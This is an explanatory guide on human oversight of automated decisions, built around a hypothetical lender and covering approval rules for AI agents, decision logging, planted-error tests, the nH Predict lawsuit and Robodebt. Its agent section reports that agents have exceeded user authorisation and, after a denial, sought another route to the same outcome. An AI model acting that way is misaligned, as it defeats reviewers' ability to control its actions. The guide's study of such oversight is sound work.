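The lender can also have reviewers approve several actions at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that request one decision on a whole plan or a batch of related actions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people review plans more critically, though they may also have rejected plans because they wanted a different feature. The lender's agent could propose one plan per applicant and ask again only when it needs to depart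 from that plan. Seeing the whole plan would also help reviewers notice when several harmless steps add up to a refusal.

### Limits set in advance

The prohibitions and automatic permissions in the lender's table are a form of what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. The lender now evaluates how well it has set the boundaries of acceptable actions, rather than whether each action was acceptable. Baum and Laux think this may still work for agents that act too fast and too often for people to correct them as they go.

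Such limits scale well because one rule covers 4,000 requests as easily as 400. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives an example from the company's own use of its coding agent. Codex may contact expected internet addresses, can't contact blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Most of its actions run inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can work without asking. An automated reviewer checks actions that reach outside the sandbox, and OpenAI reports that with this reviewer Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

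But limits work only if somebody foresees the dangerous cases. A lender that bars its agent from refusing loans might easily forget to stop it from closing incomplete applications.

Approval rules also depend on the agent keeping to its scope. Developers, including Anthropic, reported in 2026 that agents had sometimes gone beyond what users authorised. An agent told not to contact credit agencies can still do so if it has a tool for contacting them. The lender should remove the tool or have separate software block the action.

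Even this may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents can respect every permission and still go beyond the task. They tend to look for another way to get the same result after a user denies a request. If the reviewer won't let the lender's agent close an application, for example, it might mark the application "withdrawn" instead. A denial should therefore cover the outcome as well as the command.

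People may also hesitate to set firm limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

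The people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which only postponed the decision. When asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among those who decided on every action.

It isn't clear why, but setting rules may have made the rule-setters feel protected. Yan also assigned some of them after random assignment had ended, and the approval rates cover only requests that their rules passed on to them. Still, the rule-setters answered about 11 requests instead of 18 and weren't any stricter, so the lender can't assume that a reviewer with 12 minutes per request will use the time well.

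The lender can partly avoid this problem by using "ask" sparingly. It should also revise its list whenever the agent gets a new tool or the log shows an action that nobody had thought of.

### What an approval request has to show

Many approval requests show the command an agent wants to run but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

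Hossain and colleagues tested how much better requests help. They had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. Twenty people used each version:

| What the request showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
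| Exact action, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Stating the consequence made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30. Real reviewers will see far fewer violations than these volunteers did, so they may be less alert.

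The stated consequence has to come from an independent record, because an agent's own account may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks what went into each file. When they also used it to block suspicious actions, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 test runs with malicious content, down from 52. Without the links between files, the software detected only 60% of violations spread over several steps, compared with 86% with them.

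A request to close the application with the missing payslip could look like this:

| Line in the request | What the reviewer can judge |
|---|---|
| Your instruction was to close applications only when the applicant has stopped responding. | Whether the action fits its purpose |
| The agent wants to set application 4417 to "closed, incomplete" today. | What exactly will happen |
| It sent two emails, and both came back as undeliverable. (Link to both) | Whether the earlier steps justify this one |
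| The applicant will not get a loan, and no underwriter has read her file. | What the steps add up to |
| Staff can reopen the application, but her interest rate offer expires today. | How much of the action they can undo |
| There is no record of a phone call. | What evidence is missing |

After reading these six lines, the reviewer would phone the applicant, but she would probably have approved the closure if the request had contained only the question "Close application 4417 as incomplete?"

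## Test the arrangement in operation and keep the evidence

The lender now has a two-step review, letters that give real reasons and approval rules for its agent, but it doesn't yet know whether any of them works. A court or regulator may eventually ask for evidence, and the lender's board should ask for it before then.

Much of the evidence organisations offer shows only that they meant well. An organisation can have a written policy, training certificates or a signature on every file even if its underwriters never open a document. Organisations' own survey answers prove little more, including those of the 67% who reported "significant" checking of AI outputs in UK government research cited by the ICO.

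A Spanish company recently offered assurances of this kind. It planned to use AI to score and rank CVs, and said that it had the tool audited periodically and that a human would always make the final decision. The data protection authority issued a formal warning anyway, according to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*. It wanted the person to be able to reach a conclusion that the tool's score hadn't already determined. (A warning isn't a sanction, and the authority doesn't have to be certain that a breach would occur.)

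Good evidence comes from tests that the arrangement could fail, such as the blind comparison or a check on whether applicants repaid their loans after underwriters overturned the decision to decline them. Wilson and colleagues plan to observe people working with AI systems as well as survey them, which should show some of what the surveys miss.

### What to record for each decision

AESIA advises logging both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. That is enough to calculate an override rate, but the lender needs more to find out why a decision went wrong:

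| Record | Example | What the lender can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Income of 1,900, from one payslip | Which fact was wrong and where it came from |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the threshold | Model 3.2, threshold 9.1% | Who else the same fault affected |
| Output and recommendation | 14%, decline | Whether the error came from the model |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | Payslip opened at 10:02, score shown at 10:21 | Whether she read the documents first |
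| First view and final decision | Decline, then decline | Whether the score changed her mind |
| Her reason | Debt payments are 38% of income | Whether the letter gave the real reason |
| Later events | Second payslip received, loan approved | Whether the first decision held up |

Software should record the times automatically, and the underwriter should write her reason before she moves to the next file. A reason added after a complaint is weak evidence of what she thought at the time.

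The lender could also test its records every few months by rerunning the recorded inputs from 20 old decisions through the recorded version of the model. If the model is a formula, it should reproduce each original score exactly. If it doesn't, something is missing from the record.

The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, and US Regulation B generally requires creditors to keep consumer applications for 25 months. Disputes can reach back much further. The Dutch fine against Uber in 2026 concerned conduct from 2018 to 2022, and an American court this year ordered an insurer to produce some documents from as early as 2017. But the lender's files contain bank statements and payslips, and data protection law doesn't let it keep them indefinitely in case of a dispute. A sensible compromise is to set a retention period for each type of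 record and remove names from the figures kept for long-term statistics.

### Plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch

In a planted-error test, the lender gives underwriters files with recommendations it knows to be wrong. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because deliberate errors in a live system could cause real ones. The lender therefore uses altered copies of closed files, in a separate copy of its system that can't send letters, contact credit agencies or change anyone's record. The screens look the same as usual. Underwriters know that these tests happen, but not when.

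The errors should resemble ones the model makes in practice, such as an income of 1,900 where the payslip shows 2,900. Each file with an error has to contain the evidence that exposes it. Two senior underwriters should check this beforehand, because reviewers can't fairly be blamed for missing an error that the file doesn't reveal. Most files should have correct recommendations, since a reviewer could otherwise score well by rejecting everything.

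Suppose the lender uses 600 files, 60 of which have wrong recommendations (all figures are again illustrative). Reviewing all 600 at 24 minutes each takes 240 hours, so the lender spreads the test over a year. The underwriters reach the right decision on 24 of the 60, or 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 53%. The interval is probably a little too narrow because the same few underwriters made all the decisions.

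The lender had told its board that underwriters catch 90% of the model's errors. If that were true, they would have caught about 54 of the 60, and a result as low as 24 would be practically impossible. The claim is therefore wrong, at least for errors like these.

Suppose the model makes 100 serious errors a month in its recommended declines. The board thought 10 of them led to wrong refusals, but at a catch rate of 40% the number is 60, with a range of about 47 to 71.

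The lender then has a few options:

- It can improve the model. To get back to 10 wrong refusals a month, it would have to reduce the errors from 100 to about 17.
- It can add reviewers. If two reviewers missed errors independently, 36% would get past both, and it would take five to bring this below 10%. In practice even five might not be enough, since an error that is hard for one underwriter to spot is usually hard for the others.
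- It can improve the review and repeat the test with new files.

Until one of these works, it has to withdraw the 90% claim and any decision that depended on it. If the board automated riskier loans because it trusted the underwriters to catch mistakes, it should reconsider that decision too.

The lender can use the records to choose which improvement to try. Suppose that in 21 of the 36 misses, the underwriter was right at first but switched after seeing the score, and in the other 15 she never noticed the problem. More reading time might help with the 15 but probably not with the 21. For those, the lender should look at how the screen presents the score and whether staff feel safe disagreeing with it. Even if nobody had switched, the underwriters would have caught only 45 of 60, or 75%.

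Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, and underwriters who suspect a test may read more carefully, so a good result calls for more caution than a bad one. The test also needs a larger sample than people tend to expect. If underwriters caught 54 of 60 planted errors, their true catch rate for such errors could still plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

### Warning signs between tests

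The lender's ordinary records can show that something is wrong long before the yearly test is complete.

*Review times* are the easiest to check. If a file takes about twenty minutes to read and a third of them close within two minutes, the underwriters aren't reading those files. American patients allege in a complaint that a system let doctors at the health insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. If this is true, anyone at the company who looked at the timestamps could have seen it. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members.

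*Override rates near zero* are more ambiguous, as the second lender's 2% rate showed. They are more worrying when they belong to a single reviewer. Under the new review, underwriters overturn almost 10% of recommended declines. An underwriter who handles 250 of these in a month should overturn about 25, so it would be strange if she overturned none.

*Large differences between reviewers* are informative only if the reviewers get similar files, so the lender should assign files at random. If each underwriter reviews 250 files and the average overturn rate is 10%, most would overturn between about 16 and 34 declines because of chance alone. If one overturns 5 and another overturns 45, the lender can't tell from the records which of them is right, so it would have to give both the same files, as in its consistency tests.

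Staff targets can be a warning sign even before there are any data. If managers reward underwriters for agreeing with the model, a low override rate is very weak evidence of the model's quality.

### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Successful complaints and appeals are not a reliable measure of how many decisions are wrong. Organisations often cite a small number of successful complaints as evidence that their decisions are good. Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat the share of appeals that succeed as the share of all decisions that are wrong. Both mistakes are easy to make when interpreting a lawsuit over an algorithm called nH Predict.

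UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of American public health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in 2023, alleging that the company used the algorithm to deny care.

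Many posts about the case mention a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have looked again at the other 9,980, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2%, if all of those were right, to almost 100%, if all were wrong.

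Official figures narrow the range a little. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. For every 1,000 denials, patients and providers appealed 180 and insurers reversed 171, while 820 went unappealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the denials were wrong, and the share could be as high as 99% if all the unappealed denials were wrong too.

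People who appeal aren't typical. They may have unusually strong cases, or a doctor willing to do the paperwork. Some people with equally strong cases are probably too ill to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable, because the patient may have sent new evidence. The reversal rate varies a lot with the type of care. The hospital association AHA, citing a companion report, says insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

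A 95% reversal rate for insurers' appealed denials is still alarming, and HHS OIG concluded that some patients were initially denied care they medically needed. But to estimate the error rate, reviewers who don't know the first result have to examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

The lender should do the same with its refusals. In its blind comparison, underwriters approved only 15% of a random sample of refused applications. If 100 applicants asked for a review in a month and 60 of them got their loan, that would not mean 60% of all refusals were mistaken, because applicants who ask for a review are not a random sample.

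#### What the nH Predict case has established so far

| Claim | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care | The plaintiffs | Disputed, and the court hasn't decided it |
| Patients won about 90% of appeals, but only 0.2% appealed | The plaintiffs | An allegation |
| Managers wanted stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction | The news organisation STAT, citing internal documents | Reported, not tested at trial |
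| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict | A 2024 Senate investigation | A finding by Senate staff, which doesn't show that the algorithm caused the increase |
| Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed nursing-facility denials | The inspector general | An official finding, but about admissions and not about ending a stay |

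InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes the STAT report. Optum, UnitedHealth's services arm, says the company doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called it "a guide" that helps inform families and caregivers about the care a patient may need.

The court dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. In the remaining claims, the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract by using AI, because its plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) postponed the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

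The order helps show which evidence matters in such a dispute. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, along with records from its internal AI review board. It must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care. It doesn't have to produce the source code, which seems sensible because code can't show whether a doctor felt free to disagree with the tool.

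In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The parties are also arguing over whether UnitedHealth may add a late defence. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums partly paid for a review process they didn't get.

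The lender makes a similar promise when it tells an applicant in a letter that an underwriter read her documents. It shouldn't say this unless it can prove it from its records.

### Robodebt

An organisation can also keep using a system despite clear evidence that it is wrong. The best-documented case is Robodebt, a scheme that Australia ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple division rather than machine learning.

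Benefits in Australia depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The software would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000 over those six months.

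Before Robodebt, officials treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, often by asking employers for payroll records. The scheme removed most of this work. The person had to explain the difference herself, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and if she couldn't explain it or didn't answer, the averaged figure could become a debt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

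Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income didn't prove a debt. He and other members ruled the same way in later cases. The government didn't appeal these rulings or apply them to other people's debts. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so few people outside the government knew of them. The department corrected individual cases but kept sending notices based on the same calculation until November 2019.

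The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. The scheme was meant to save money, but the commission put its net cost to the government at about A$565 million. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debts.

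The tribunal rulings had already exposed the problem. Checking a random sample of debts against payslips would also have exposed it within weeks, but this wouldn't have helped unless someone had to act on the result. The commission recommended a system for identifying significant tribunal decisions and bringing them to the attention of senior lawyers.

For the lender, this means somebody has to check after every successful complaint whether the same fault affected other people. If an applicant shows that the software misread her payslip, the lender should find everyone whose payslip had the same layout and correct their files too, without waiting for them to complain.

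### Who answers for what

Suppose the lender bought the software that reads payslips, and it misread an income of 2,900 as 1,900. The provider, the lender and the underwriter could each blame the other two, so they should agree on their responsibilities beforehand.

| | Answers for | At fault for the misread payslip if |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The system's stated accuracy and limits, and faults that appear after the sale | The software misreads payslips more often than the instructions state |
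| Deployer | Where and how it uses the system, thresholds, staffing, incentives, testing and putting mistakes right | It used the software on a type of payslip the provider had excluded, or gave underwriters six seconds a file |
| Reviewer | Considering the case honestly, with the time and powers she has | The payslip was on her screen, she had twenty minutes and she didn't look at it |

More than one party can be at fault, but the lender should answer to the applicant for all of it, because she has no contract with the software company and can't know whose mistake it was. This largely fits AESIA's guide, which makes the deployer responsible for the system's behaviour in use and for how much autonomy it has, while the provider's work continues after launch.

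A deployer that outsources decisions is still responsible for them. NaviHealth handled half of the requests in the HHS inspector general's review and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. The inspector general questioned whether insurers were training and overseeing their contractors appropriately.

If a reviewer and her colleagues each catch about 40% of planted errors, the problem is the poor design of the lender's review rather than one employee's carelessness.

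### When to suspend a system

The AI Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender should decide in advance what would count, because once a problem appears there will always be a reason to wait another month. It might suspend automated refusals if:

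- a court, tribunal or regulator rejects the method behind them, even in a single case;
- a fault affects a whole group of applicants and the lender can't yet tell who they are;
- the records no longer show who decided or on what basis;
- the reviewers' catch rate falls clearly below the figure that justified using the system.

AESIA recommends having a way to deactivate the system immediately and a plan for keeping the service running. Without the plan, people will hesitate to switch the system off. If the lender switched off its model, reading all 10,000 applications would take about 3,333 hours a month, three times what its eight underwriters can do. Most applicants would have to wait, which for some would amount to a refusal. The lender therefore needs a simpler fallback, such as its transparent score, and has to test it in advance.

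Suspending the system stops new mistakes, but the lender also has to reopen the files it already got wrong. It can find those files only if it recorded which version of the model handled each one.

### What regulators will look for

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, announced in November 2026 that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will cover automated decisions in recruitment, with a focus on tools that screen candidates. The action concerns the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the right of access, which includes finding out how such a decision was made. National authorities join voluntarily and the action starts during 2027, so it isn't yet clear which countries will take part. In earlier actions, some authorities sent out questionnaires and others opened formal investigations.

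This action covers the lender's hiring but not its loans. If the lender ranks job applicants by score, an authority could reasonably ask how many rejected candidates' applications a person read, how long that took, how often recruiters departed from the ranking and what candidates receive when they ask for an explanation. These questions are an inference from the announced focus and from what the British and Spanish regulators have examined.

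The lender can try answering these questions for 20 candidates it rejected last month, including some from the bottom of the ranking. If its records don't show whether anyone opened those applications, it should treat the rejections as solely automated and fix the process before an authority asks.
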